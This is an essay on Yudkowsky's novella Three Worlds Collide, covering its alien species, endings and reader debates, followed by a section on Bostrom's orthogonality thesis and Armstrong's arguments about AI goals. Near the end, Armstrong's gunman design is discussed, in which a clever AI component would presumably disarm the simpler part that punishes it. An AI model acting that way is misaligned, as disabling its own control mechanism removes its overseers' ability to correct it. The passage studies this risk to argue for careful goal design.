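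The aliens then transmit a large part of their equivalent of the internet. A translation program, with a stated confidence of 70 percent, translates their greeting as saying that the humans have not kicked them and "therefore you eat babies". The crew laughs. By the next day they have watched the aliens' recordings, in which tall crystalline creatures chase tiny figures over sharp rocks, catch them in pincers and swallow them.

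The figures are the aliens' children. Alien brains are small and dense, so even a tiny child has a full-sized brain. The children can talk through flickering lights inside their bodies, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. "Preteens" would have been a better translation than "babies", but the crew calls the species Babyeaters. A parent may have a hundred children, and one survives.

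### A history of the word "good"

The ship's psychologist, who has just become humanity's only Xenopsychologist because of the discovery, works out how this began. The Babyeaters' ancestors produced hundreds of young in a season, as many fish do. When they were about as clever as chimpanzees, they began tending edible crystal, a kind of farming, and formed tribes to guard their land. Each tribe kept and fed all its young in common pens, but could never grow enough crystal for all of them.

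A parent who put more children in the pen could expect more of them to survive, so no parent gained by having fewer. But the tribe raised more young if the adults culled the children in the pen and gave the survivors more food and attention. Adults who hid a child or favored their own during the cull were cheating the rest of the tribe, which treated them as traitors.

Over many generations the Babyeaters evolved emotions that supported the winnowing and its enforcement. As their societies grew more complicated, they came to depend on honour, friendship and loyalty, as human societies do, and natural selection built these new feelings out of the old ones. A Babyeater's admiration for an honest neighbour therefore evolved from approval of parents who did not spare their young. The Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and the symbol for "wrong" also means "mercy". The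 strange greeting makes sense in this light, because the Babyeaters thought it was good of the humans to hold their fire and so presumed that humans ate babies.

Darwin left open whether his bee killed her brothers for the sake of the hive or because she thought brothers ought to die. The same question can be answered for the Babyeaters, whose winnowing of their children began as population control but no longer has that purpose. Once they had advanced technology, they could have altered their bodies to have one child at a time, which would have controlled the population without any killing. They chose not to, because they regarded the winnowing as the central truth of life.

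What the Babyeaters do want is less clear. One early reader took their basic value to be individual sacrifice for the group and found it almost disappointingly familiar. Another replied that their terminal value was eating babies, and that the benefit to the tribe played no part in their moral reasoning. A third asked whether the eating mattered or only the winnowing, in which case the humans might pass off contraception as their own version of it. The Babyeaters' refusal to change their bodies fits all three readings, since bearing one child at a time would have ended the sacrifice, the winnowing and the eating.

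### Why restraint usually loses

Biologists have good reason to doubt this history, because it relies on *group selection*, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it outlast or outgrow groups that don't. In his 2007 essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky had mocked earlier biologists for using it too freely. Some of them believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. But if some foxes in a valley have fewer cubs, they leave more rabbits for all the foxes, including those that keep breeding freely. The foxes that breed freely have more descendants, so restraint dies out.

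Restraint can spread only if its benefits go mainly to other restrained foxes. Yudkowsky gave the condition as C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>, where C is the loss to the animal that holds back, B is the gain to its neighbours, and F<sub>ST</sub> measures how closely related neighbours are on average. If a fox loses 0.1 surviving cubs through restraint and its neighbours gain 0.5, C/B is 0.2, so the neighbours would have to be more closely related than first cousins, whose relatedness is 0.125.

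He also described a simulation in which altruism lowered an animal's fitness by 3 percent and all-altruist groups did twice as well as selfish ones. Altruists and selfish animals both persisted when each group had 25 members and migrants from other groups replaced a fifth of the animals that died. Selfishness took over completely if the groups had 50 members or the fitness loss rose to 6 percent.

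These conditions are rare but possible. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, gives an example from mice. A male with one copy of a certain gene variant passes it on in 85 to 95 percent of his sperm, while a male with two copies is sterile. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that the variant should reach a frequency of 70 percent, but its actual frequency was 36 percent. Mice live in small groups, usually with two males, and a group dies out when both are sterile, which removes many copies of the variant.

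Punishment makes group selection easier because it can leave cheaters with fewer descendants. Suppose that a Babyeater who hides a child gains one extra descendant if nobody notices and loses two if somebody does. With an even chance of discovery, it loses half a descendant on average by hiding a child, however distantly it is related to its neighbours. Punishing takes effort, though, which a parent could avoid by leaving the job to others. The Babyeaters deal with this by punishing anyone who fails to punish.

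The same arithmetic would preserve nearly any custom, kind or cruel, so something else has to favour the winnowing. In the comments under the first part, Yudkowsky attributed it to war. Tribes often exterminated one another, and those that raised more adults presumably tended to win. Because the species has no separate sexes, there were no females for the victors to spare, and a defeated tribe left no descendants. This fits the conditions that *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists as most favourable to group selection, which include the extinction of entire groups with no survivors joining new ones.

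### Objections to the biology

A commenter named Carl, unpersuaded, asked why parents who could recognise their own young didn't keep them in separate pens, which would have required far less policing. He also thought the common pen would collapse, because food put into it would feed everybody's children, so a parent would do better to neglect its farming and spawn more. Tribes could survive only by punishing poor farmers, and that would reduce the number of children to eat.

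He imagined a tribe that spends 90 percent of its effort on reproduction and 10 percent on food. It has 5,000 young and eats all but 30, the most it can feed. If young and food both increase in proportion to effort, a tribe that spent about 95 percent of its effort on food could raise some 285 children with none left over, and it would soon overrun its neighbours.

Yudkowsky replied that young Babyeaters need few resources until they start to grow quickly, which is when the winnowing happens. If a hundred small children use fewer resources than one adolescent, a tribe saves little by having fewer children. He added that natural selection often fails to produce improvements that look simple. Carl conceded that the story was surprising rather than impossible. He believed that evolution would often produce values at least as abhorrent, and complained that Yudkowsky had weakened a good point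 by choosing an unlikely example.

Yudkowsky admitted that he needed baby-eating aliens and had written the "bottom line first", adding the evolutionary explanation afterwards. He was willing to defend it as fiction but said he would have to rethink it from scratch as a claim about real life. That level of confidence is right, because the explanation shows how a species might come to value infanticide without breaking any rule of biology he knew of, but not how often this would happen.

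A contributor to TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide* asked why the Babyeaters would see anything moral in getting rid of surplus children. The contributor argued that animals with huge broods don't usually become attached to each of their young, and that a mouse that neglects a runt is not making a noble sacrifice.

The Xenopsychologist's account partly explains why Babyeater parents love their children. The winnowing moved the species from its fishlike beginnings towards having fewer surviving young and looking after them better, and parental love is an advantage in that way of life. According to the aliens' own texts, parents love the children they eat, and overcoming this love makes the act holy. The tribes would also have had no need to punish merciful parents if no parent had ever felt merciful. But it would have been more efficient for parents to start loving their children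 after the winnowing, when they knew which ones would live. Perhaps parents who felt nothing for the young in the pen would not have grown food for them.

### Wade's beetles

When readers questioned the biology, Yudkowsky pointed out that group selection had produced cannibalism in a laboratory. He referred them to his 2007 essay, which describes the experiment but predates the Babyeaters.

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles by selecting whole populations rather than individuals. In some lines he repeatedly chose the populations with the most adults to found the next round, and in others those with the fewest. Selection on groups worked quickly. After nine rounds, the populations averaged 178 beetles in the first set of lines and 20 in the second, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division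 of Labor*.

According to Yudkowsky, the beetles in the small populations did not restrain their breeding. Instead, the adults ate eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". This makes sense because a beetle that eats another's young gets a meal and removes a competitor, while one that lays fewer eggs only loses descendants. He thought the older biologists had overlooked this possibility because they wanted nature to be harmonious.

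The results were more mixed than that. Goldsby and colleagues agree that cannibalism was higher in the lines that Wade selected for small populations. But in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, a 2024 essay that discusses the beetles and the Babyeaters together, Carlsmith reports checking the paper Yudkowsky had cited. He found that adults in those lines ate eggs and larvae at a lower average rate than the unselected controls, and he found nothing about female larvae. Wade explained that the averages concealed large differences. Some of the small populations were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Yudkowsky had said that such selection would obviously not produce restraint, but laying fewer eggs looks much like it.

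The beetles are also an awkward parallel for the Babyeaters. Wade selected for populations with few adults, whereas war between Babyeater tribes would favour tribes with many. He also selected for large populations, which are a closer match, but Goldsby and colleagues say cannibalism fell in those. The Babyeaters were short of food, so killing some of their young could still have left them with more adults, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

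Group selection can also produce gentleness. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*, written by a supporter of group selection, describes how William Muir bred caged hens for egg production in two ways. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, the result was vicious birds that attacked one another, and production fell. He got peaceful birds by breeding from all the hens in the best cages, and production rose by 160 percent in six generations. A species that evolved through competition between groups might therefore be kinder than we are or resemble the Babyeaters, depending on what made some groups more successful than others.

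### A science without forgiveness

The Babyeaters' values are consistent with one another. They believe stories exist to stimulate the moral instincts, so all their stories are about sacrifice and loss. In nearly all their science fiction, the aliens eat their children too. Sometimes wise elder aliens explain that no species could become intelligent and cooperative any other way.

The Babyeaters have also found a way to live in peace, though they have no concept of forgiveness. Every early war ended in extermination, because anyone who did wrong had to die. Then some Babyeaters developed the idea of a reasonable mistake. A group that reached a false conclusion from too little evidence had no inherent flaw, so there was no need to kill its members. Many Babyeaters thought this idea immoral, and those who used the scientific method killed everyone who rejected it. The species has had no wars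 since, though it still executes individual heretics.

Babyeater children don't share this harmony. Every adult Babyeater was once a child in danger of being eaten, and the children in the recordings run away and plead. Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays may be at odds with himself once a week, if his preferences change at midnight, whereas a Babyeater's values seem to reverse only once in its life. The adults, whose values have already reversed, make the decisions.

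One of the crew asks whether the humans could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The Confessor, the ship's guardian of sanity, says gently that he doesn't believe it works that way. The species' history suggests that appealing to a Babyeater's honour or its love of its tribe would give it no reason to stop the winnowing, because those feelings grew out of its approval of the practice.

The Xenopsychologist thinks it would be worse if the Babyeaters came to see the winnowing as a crime, because they would still believe that criminals deserve no mercy. Nearly every adult would be guilty of an enormous wrong, and they would hunt one another down until none were left. Changing one value would not give them a human outlook, because humans who learn that they have done something dreadful can also draw on ideas of remorse and pardon.

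### Whether to stop them

The second part, "War and/or Peace", is about what the humans should do. By then they know that the children die slowly, in their parents' stomachs. If one child in a hundred survives, the adults eat 99 for each one that grows up, so leaving the Babyeaters alone means accepting the deaths of far more thinking beings than it spares. The humans' better technology probably gives them the power to intervene. Yet, as Watts noticed, the crew finds it surprisingly hard to explain why baby-eating is wrong. The Babyeaters would have no trouble condemning humans. In a few of their stories, explorers meet monsters who don't eat their children, and the only thing to do is exterminate them.

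Yudkowsky wanted the choice to be difficult. If the Babyeaters had been orcs, he told readers, the humans could simply have wiped them out. He thought a conflict between two kinds of good made a better story. One LessWrong reader found the crew's urge to act unconvincing and expected real people to condemn the Babyeaters loudly and then do nothing.

In the comments, Carl said he would prefer a Babyeater world to one full of paperclips. Yudkowsky chose the paperclips, as long as the machine making them was not simulating sentient minds. Another commenter, Richard Hollerith, thought packing all matter into black holes was the most evil goal he could imagine, because it would destroy every future possibility, while suffering eventually ends. Yudkowsky still preferred the black holes to the Babyeaters. He guessed there was an 80 percent chance that Hollerith would give up his view under most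 reasonable ways of working out what he would think if he knew more and thought faster. Hollerith replied that a number given without reasoning was worthless.

One reader, who would rather have been a Babyeater than see the universe turned into paperclips, concluded that human morality was less unified than Yudkowsky believed. A few first reactions to a story are weak evidence, and one participant admitted having little faith in their own. But Yudkowsky's account of moral disagreement depends on humans mostly asking the same question, and people who knew his arguments well disagreed about whether the Babyeaters were worse than nothing at all. Before his human characters act, a second alien ship arrives, carrying a species that will want to change both the humans and the Babyeaters.

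## 2009: the Superhappies, the proposed bargain and the two endings

The second alien ship looks like a blob covered in tentacles, and the human crew finds it revolting. In their first message, the aliens say they are glad to meet humanity, love it and want it to be "super happy", and they ask whether it would like to have sex. They can already write English because the Babyeaters passed on everything the humans had sent them.

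### One system for genes and thoughts

The alien spokesman asks Akon, the human commander, whether humans really use DNA for inheritance and nerve cells for thought, and breaks down in tears when Akon says they do. The ship's Engineer guesses that the aliens use a single system for both, so they would exchange thoughts along with genes when they mate. The Xenopsychologist thinks this was probably their only way of talking to one another from the beginning. The aliens' idea of love depends on this exchange, which humans lack, and they have crossed space hoping to find another species that has it.

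A commenter on the third part of the novella, *The Super Happy People (3/8)* (2009), doubted that such a species could evolve. The commenter argued that genes need a molecule that stores a lot of information, but large molecules drift slowly and so would carry quick thoughts poorly. This is a good objection to the biology, but it affects the plot little, because the plot requires only a species that feels other creatures' pain directly.

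Once they had the technology, the aliens eliminated bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. They have no crime or war. They never say anything they disbelieve, which rules out modesty and fiction as well as lies. But they kept what they call a general ability to feel what others feel, and learning about the Babyeaters' children incapacitates nearly the whole crew. Three sisters take command. They are *kiritsugu*, who can set their feelings aside in an emergency. One of them, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, does the negotiating. She calls her people the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People, which readers shorten to Superhappies.

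The Superhappies' empathy is less general than they believe. They had assumed that childbirth is as pleasurable for humans as it is for them, so their greeting included a pornographic film that disgusted the humans. Another commenter on the third part noticed that they seem only to match other creatures' experiences to their own nearest equivalents. Yudkowsky had accused human authors of the same mistake in his essay on funny suits.

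### Humanity in the Babyeaters' place

Akon tells the Lady 3rd that his crew would like to respect the Babyeaters' choices, but that the Babyeaters' children are unwilling victims. She soon makes the same argument about humans, saying that they could have abolished suffering but didn't, and that the Superhappies now share the pain. Akon protests that humans chose this. She replies that choice matters less to her species than to his, and that human children never made that choice. She says that a hurt child doesn't think about what the pain means and only wants it to stop, and that if any child anywhere calls for an end to pain, the Superhappies will answer, even if it takes 65,536 ships.

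Akon also argues that she is being inconsistent, because the Superhappies feel pain when others do and so must think that pain is sometimes worth having. She answers that they never added an exception for pain to their empathy because they didn't expect to meet a species that had failed to repair itself. She adds that if they met one they couldn't repair, they would replace the shared pain with an urge to help.

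One commenter thought Akon gave up too easily at this point. The Lady 3rd had admitted that her species put off altering itself because there were easier options, and Akon could have said the same for humanity. People don't treasure a broken finger, but they may worry that whatever removes the pain will also remove something they do treasure. After the film, the humans had reason to doubt that the Superhappies understood them well enough to alter them.

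Michael Vassar, also commenting on the third part, thought the parallel with the Babyeaters was faulty. He argued that humans don't face the same kind of threat, because they can feel the attraction of a life without pain, while a Babyeater isn't attracted to sparing its children. Another reader replied that Babyeaters presumably dislike suffering too but think the winnowing matters more, just as humans dislike suffering but think governing themselves matters more. That similarity is real, but it doesn't remove the difference Vassar described. Nobody in the crew is tempted to eat a child, while Akon privately wonders why doctors only partly numb a screaming ten-year-old's broken finger.

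He puts this doubt to the Confessor in the fourth part, *Interlude with the Confessor (4/8)*. The Confessor replies with a summary of Yudkowsky's theory of "right". The Babyeaters do what is baby-eating and the Superhappies do what is super happy. Neither species is asking the question that humans ask, so neither is evidence that humanity went wrong. Akon learned all this at sixteen, and it doesn't help him. It implies that the Lady 3rd hasn't refuted him, but he still has to work out whether humans, by their own standard, ought to have numbed the whole finger.

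### The terms

By the fifth part, the crew plans to use the Superhappies' biotechnology to alter the Babyeater children so that they never want to eat their own young. Humans would sterilize the adults, imprison any who resisted, and kill most of them if prisons cost too much. Akon starts to describe the analogous treatment of humans, and the Master of Fandom, the crew's expert on fiction, tells him that many people aboard have already pointed it out.

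The Lady 3rd offers a deal in which all three species change, although humanity is in no position to refuse. The crew estimates that the Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans. Their ship is growing by 2 percent an hour, which would let it split in two every 35 hours.

| Species | What it gives up | What it takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating sentient children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | A new life cycle in which the young become self-aware only after the hunt, though they may still flee, scream and make simple spoken objections |
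| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Extra infants, most of which they eat just before sentience; by request, the Superhappies' equivalent of love, which would also let the two species have sex with mechanical aids |
| Superhappies | Some of the simplicity of their pleasures, if the total does not fall significantly | Extra infants, eaten in the same way; art that humans enjoy; a sense of humour, but without lying |

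The eating is meant to compensate the Babyeaters for having to change their most sacred custom. The other two species will adopt a harmless version of the custom, which should make the universe better by Babyeater standards. Akon observes that nobody in his own crew had thought of compensating the Babyeaters.

The Superhappies give up very little by their present values, since more complicated pleasures are still pleasures and an infant that isn't sentient can't suffer. But they ask the humans to give up a lot by human standards.

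Humans may not want what they are offered in return either. One reader of the fourth part couldn't see why people would make large concessions to give the Superhappies romance or better art, when people mostly want the Superhappies to leave them alone. Another, commenting on Watts's essay, summed up the deal as humans being forced to eat their children and like it in exchange for some art and jokes. The Babyeaters could make a similar complaint if they value the sacrifice of a child who can think and whom they love, since a mindless body that screams on cue would only imitate that sacrifice.

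### Why a deal can beat war and still be worth escaping

While the others debate, the Engineer compares the Babyeaters' scientific archive with humanity's. Their values for one physical constant differ by ten orders of magnitude, and a test shows that the Babyeaters' value is correct. Human physicists had hidden the true value because it means any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can turn a star into a supernova. Since destroying a star also destroys its starlines, humanity could cut itself off from the Superhappies.

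An example with invented scores shows how this changes the bargain. Each species scores the outcomes on its own scale, where 0 is war and 100 is a universe run exactly as it would like.

| Outcome (invented scores) | Babyeaters | Humans | Superhappies |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Lady 3rd's terms | 30 | 20 | 85 |
| Milder terms for humans | 30 | 45 | 70 |
| Humans cut themselves off, before counting the cost | 30 | 90 | 60 |

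If the only alternative is war, all three should accept the Lady 3rd's terms. But the humans would get 90 points from escaping and only 20 from the bargain, so they should escape if doing so loses them less than 70. If they have to sacrifice a colony to cut themselves off, and they value that loss at 40, they end up with 50 and should still escape, whereas a loss of 75 would leave them with 15, so they should accept the bargain.

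The milder terms follow one reader's suggestion to switch pain off by default and let people turn it back on. That would answer the Lady 3rd's point about children, who can't consent. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the deal with the largest product of gains, measuring each party's gain from what it would get if the talks failed. The Lady 3rd's terms give 30 × 20 × 85 = 51,000, and the milder terms give 30 × 45 × 70 = 94,500, so the milder terms are better by Nash's rule. This holds even though nobody can compare a Babyeater's points with a human's, because doubling one species' scale doubles both products.

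The rule depends on what happens if the talks fail. Once the humans can escape and keep 50 points, they should refuse both deals. Another reader suggested that the humans use their escape as leverage, by threatening to blow up the star and leave the Babyeater children to die unless the Superhappies left humanity alone. Nobody in the story makes this threat, and the Superhappies bargain without knowing that the humans have a way out.

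The story is harsher than the example because the Babyeaters reject the terms, as the Lady 3rd predicted, and she intends to impose the changes on them anyway. Since they refused, they may have preferred even war. One reader asked how an offer could be fair if the side that wrote it was happy with it and another side refused it. Akon still thinks the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side. He may be right, but they would then have needed the Babyeaters' agreement.

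### The ending in which humanity accepts

The crew first considers blowing up the star where the three ships have met, which would kill them but keep humanity safe. Then Akon points out that the Superhappies would also lose their route to the Babyeaters, and the children would go on being eaten. He tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept the bargain, though he can't speak for all humankind. She asks whether humans are allied with the Babyeaters, he says no without thinking, and her ship destroys the Babyeater ship.

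The fifth part ends with the pilot lunging at Akon and the Confessor drawing a stunner. Yudkowsky had written two continuations and told readers that the second would count as the true ending only if somebody thought of it before he posted the first. One commenter correctly guessed the second by reasoning that if the first option was to cooperate, the other must be to defect by destroying Huygens, the colony that links the meeting place to the rest of humanity.

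In the "Normal Ending", the Confessor stuns the pilot, and the deal goes ahead. Some weeks later, crowds on Earth wait for the Superhappy fleet, whose ships now have a crystalline beauty meant to please both humans and Babyeaters. A quarter of Akon's crew have killed themselves, and he suspects the proportion on Earth is higher. Many parents have also killed their children. The survivors hide this from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop it. Akon pinches his arm hard to feel pain one last time, then boards a ship in tears. In the closing line, he lives happily ever after.

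Akon had told his officers that the change would make people less than human, though not by much, because they would keep art, stories and love. He therefore treats pain as something people can do without. He also puts the lives of the Babyeaters' children and fair dealing with the Superhappies above humanity's wish to stay as it is.

He expects the survivors to regret the suicides even more once they have changed, and to regret not having eaten the dead infants. The treatment, like the pill in Yudkowsky's essay, would make them approve of the result whether or not he chose well, so their later happiness won't be evidence that he did.

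### The ending in which humanity escapes

In the "True Ending", the Confessor stuns Akon instead. He says that Akon was sane but honest, and would have kept his word. The ship returns to Huygens and warns the colony that its route to Earth will close in three hours and forty-one minutes, and that everyone still there will die within half an hour after that. The president of the colony's main financial exchange says this isn't enough time to evacuate even ten percent of the planet's children. With eight hours, she could call in ships from Earth and save everyone. When she demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship, her own Confessor stuns her.

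The star explodes, killing about fifteen billion people, including the crew. Some of the dead are children in ships that waited too long to take on one more passenger. The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters, so they will rescue the Babyeater children. The pilot's last message to humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

If the crew had waited nine hours, they might have been too late, because in the other ending a Superhappy ship follows close behind the returning humans, supposedly to offer help. The crew don't know this, though, and their hurry looks odd because the Lady 3rd had said that her people would spend several weeks on the Babyeaters before turning to humanity. The president is right that the crew are killing billions of people on a guess about when the Superhappies will come.

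Nobody would have died under the treaty. The sacrifice makes sense only if the change the treaty required is almost as bad as human extinction. The crew must also think that pain and embarrassment are part of something worth keeping intact, or that no outsider may change a species without its consent. The second reason is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to value unhappiness.

In the epilogue, the crew have nine minutes before the blast reaches them, and they spend them joking and coming to terms with what they have done. The Confessor admits that he raped and murdered a girl when he was seventeen, and he hopes that destroying Huygens makes up for it. When the Engineer points out that they have just killed fifteen billion people, the Confessor replies that this is the amusing part. He compares the crew to the men who bombed Hiroshima, who could kill so many because they only had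 to press a button and believed it was right. When the pilot asks whether he means that destroying Huygens was wrong, he says no, and explains that the belief is enough whether or not it is true.

The Engineer is in great distress, and one of the others suggests that the Confessor could stun him so that he never wakes up. The Engineer refuses, reasoning that if pain is that terrible, the Superhappies were right. He is living by the principle he killed for, though nobody asked the people of Huygens whether they shared it.

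The humanity he saves also differs somewhat from the reader's. In the fourth part, the Confessor reveals that this society has legalized non-consensual sex, and that he and others who remembered the old world nearly tried to overthrow the government over it. Readers argued about this passage at length. Yudkowsky said he had imagined a culture that had redrawn the boundaries of consent rather than abolished them. One reader thought Yudkowsky wanted an example of an altered human value as abhorrent as anything the Superhappies might do. Another objected that he had used a word for real violence without showing what it had come to mean.

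If the passage works as intended, the crew are defending values that have already changed beyond what their ancestors could accept. They can answer that humans made that change themselves. This supports the argument about consent but makes it hard to claim that they are preserving human values as such.

### How readers took it

Watts wrote *In Praise of Baby-Eating* soon after the Superhappies appeared, when, as he put it, nothing had blown up yet. He admired the biology of both alien species and expected a catastrophic battle. He couldn't have known that humans would do most of the killing and make up most of the dead.

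In the discussion under his essay, one reader called the Superhappies overreactors who judged human life by their own disgust at any suffering and ignored what the experience is like for humans. A second reader answered that two bowls of rice a day would delight a starving man and make Bill Gates miserable, so calling a pain mild assumes somebody's standard. The first reader agreed that the sufferer's own experience is what counts, and said this was why the Superhappies were wrong about adults. That argument doesn't work for children, whose experience the Lady 3rd describes fairly accurately.

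Many readers sided with her. One said it would be fine if the Superhappies led the universe to collapse into pure pleasure. Another never found them abhorrent and saw nothing evil in offering the weakest humans a painless life. According to *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an unsigned article on the fan wiki All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions to the novella is surprise that the "Normal Ending" isn't the one readers are supposed to prefer.

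The article attributes the problem to how Yudkowsky designed the aliens. It interprets the pilot as rejecting *wireheading*, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres at the expense of everything else. People dislike that idea because a wirehead has no friends, makes nothing and discovers nothing. The Superhappies have friends, make things and discover things, and they came to the exploded star out of curiosity, like everyone else. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, but the article says the Superhappies offer the life of Archimedes satisfied, which is much harder to turn down.

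The article explains well why readers like the Superhappies, but it leaves out their use of force. Someone could think the Superhappies' life better than ours and still object to having it imposed, just as a person might admire monks without wanting to be forced to join a monastery. The article also discusses the eating of infants only briefly, though many readers would find that harder to accept than the loss of pain.

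Yudkowsky knew he had made the Superhappies attractive. He told one reader that they were "as nice as an alien species can possibly get" while remaining utterly alien and opposed to human values, and he remarked that some readers had come to agree with them. In his introduction to *Three Worlds Collide*, he listed metaethics and "other issues of rational conduct" as subjects of the novella, and said that it had proved "widely popular and widely criticized". A story meant to illustrate such points can succeed even if readers prefer the wrong ending. On his theory of "right", those readers may be mistaken about what human values imply, or may have noticed something about those values that he missed.

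Robin Hanson, on whose blog the story appeared, distrusted fiction as a way to argue about morality. In a comment under the epilogue, which the online quotations page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* attributes to him, he said that Yudkowsky should seriously consider writing more fiction, but that he couldn't see how it helped anyone overcome bias. He argued that because people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, a good writer can shift them by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. He assumed that Yudkowsky had chosen dilemmas to move readers towards Yudkowsky's own beliefs, and saw no reason to think those better than any other novelist's. He would rather read philosophers who state their arguments openly.

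Hanson's point about order applies to this story. Readers meet the Babyeaters first, and many will want to rescue their children before learning that a stronger species feels the same way about human children. If the Superhappies had arrived first, readers might have decided that no species should rewrite another, and then found it harder to justify saving the Babyeaters' young. Yudkowsky's order exposes an inconsistency that readers may have, but it doesn't show which of the two judgements they should give up.

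### Whether the Superhappies are too human

The Superhappies may seem a poor example of an inhuman mind if they have friends, curiosity and a conscience. Vassar thought they came across as East Asian. In his view, a truly alien species should differ from humanity in ways unrelated to the differences between human cultures. A contributor to TV Tropes asked why three civilizations with completely different moral codes would all insist that others adopt their way of life.

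Some of the resemblance comes from the translation. A program generates the Lady 3rd's face and manner, and it is on its sixteenth version by the time she presents her terms. Akon finds that version much easier to talk to. He had earlier asked to see what the aliens really look like, and saw writhing blobs that hurt his eyes. He remembers them when this sympathetic woman suggests that everyone should eat infants. She has no sense that a human might find this worse than a broken finger.

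But translation can't account for everything the Superhappies have in common with people. They came to investigate the star, and they are in anguish over children they have never met. The Confessor says they aren't so far from humanity, and that humans nearly took the same path when they first had the biotechnology. The two species differ mostly in how much weight they give to things both recognise. The Superhappies care about consent, for instance, but much less than they care about ending pain.

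The objection is largely right about the Superhappies. Yudkowsky built them out of human goals, so they are not evidence that an intelligent mind could have goals unconnected to ours. But they do undermine the hope that aliens would be safe if they shared some of our values. Akon complains that all three species have empathy and a sense of fairness, and that this only lets them "be horrible by each others' standards." A species that didn't care about children would have had no reason to send 65,536 ships to spare them even minor pain, though it might have come to take the planet. The Pebblesorters are the earlier example of minds with no human concerns.

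## 2012 to 2026: the orthogonality thesis and what a story can prove

Three years after the Superhappies appeared, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea behind these stories. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he proposed the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (his term for a terminal value). He pictured intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph, orthogonal, or at right angles, to each other. Nearly every point on the graph is a possible mind.

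Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. By that standard, Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays can be highly intelligent whether or not he is irrational. Bostrom's own examples were machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi forever. He allowed a few exceptions. For instance, a mind that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system lacks the memory to hold a complicated goal.

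An obvious objection to the thesis is that a clever enough mind would learn what is good and then want it. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and if he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom didn't want to rely on a disputed theory, so he gave three ways for the thesis to be true even if Hume was wrong. A mind might have another desire strong enough to override any that its moral beliefs produced. It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it pursued a goal without having anything we would call a belief or a desire. The first is the easiest to accept, because people often know what they ought to do and want something else more.

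Bostrom said in a footnote that he was claiming only that such minds are possible, and that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. People who discuss the thesis now call the claim that such minds are possible *weak orthogonality*. *Strong orthogonality* adds that an odd goal makes a capable mind no harder to build or sustain than the goal itself requires. Biko's machine has to be able to count to 91 and move pebbles. If strong orthogonality is true, wanting heaps of 91 adds no other difficulty, and the machine needs no blind spot or flaw in its reasoning.

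Some goals may be exceptions to the strong form. In a 2026 discussion, one LessWrong reader suggested the goal of covering the universe in paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. The goal takes one line to state, but a mind that had it would somehow have to keep the false belief from affecting the rest of its arithmetic. The reader didn't know whether anyone could build such a mind.

### Armstrong's super-agent and his gunman

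Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He thought the thesis was false if taken literally, so he excluded goals that refer to the mind's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that writing one down would take five planets' worth of material. He claimed that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

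Armstrong's first argument uses AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes reward. AIXI works equally well with any reward signal, so its skill doesn't depend on its goal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined giving an agent like it some goal and asking it to design a machine that could run in our world and pursue the same goal. If the design would work, such a machine is possible.

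Anyone who rejects the thesis has to say that, for some goals, the super-agent would fail, a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail, any alien society would fail, and evolution could never produce an efficient creature with that goal. Armstrong called these claims extraordinarily strong, but acknowledged that they all follow from the denier's starting claim that no efficient machine with the goal can exist. The list therefore shows how much the denier has to accept, but its items aren't independent reasons to think the denier is wrong.

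He also argued from human behaviour. A person with a gun to their head will apply all their intelligence to whatever task the gunman sets, and some employees have organized the logistics of genocide for a salary. Armstrong suggested building a machine with one part in the gunman's role and another in the captive's. A simple part would measure progress towards the goal and punish failure, and a clever part would work hard to avoid the punishment. But the clever part's only goal is survival, so it would presumably disarm the simple part if it could. Armstrong thought a humanlike clever part would soon adopt the assigned goal, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors, but this gives little assurance that a mind unlike ours would do the same.

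His argument from *oracles*, machines that answer questions accurately, is better. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is to build heaps of 91. The machine asks the oracle what would happen if it took each available action, then picks the one that leads to the most heaps. Together the two make a superintelligent heap-builder. To deny this, a critic would have to say either that nobody can build an oracle or that an oracle stops working when the machine consulting it has the wrong goal.

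Armstrong thought it even less likely that all superintelligent machines would end up with the same few goals. He repeated an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Designers who suspected their machine's goals would drift towards morality, he argued, could also try to prevent the drift. He concluded that people who build AI can't rely on high intelligence to supply good goals and will have to work on the goals directly.

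### Titanium cubes

A shorter argument, about microscopic titanium cubes, appears in *Orthogonality*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument comes after a dialogue between two alien birds.

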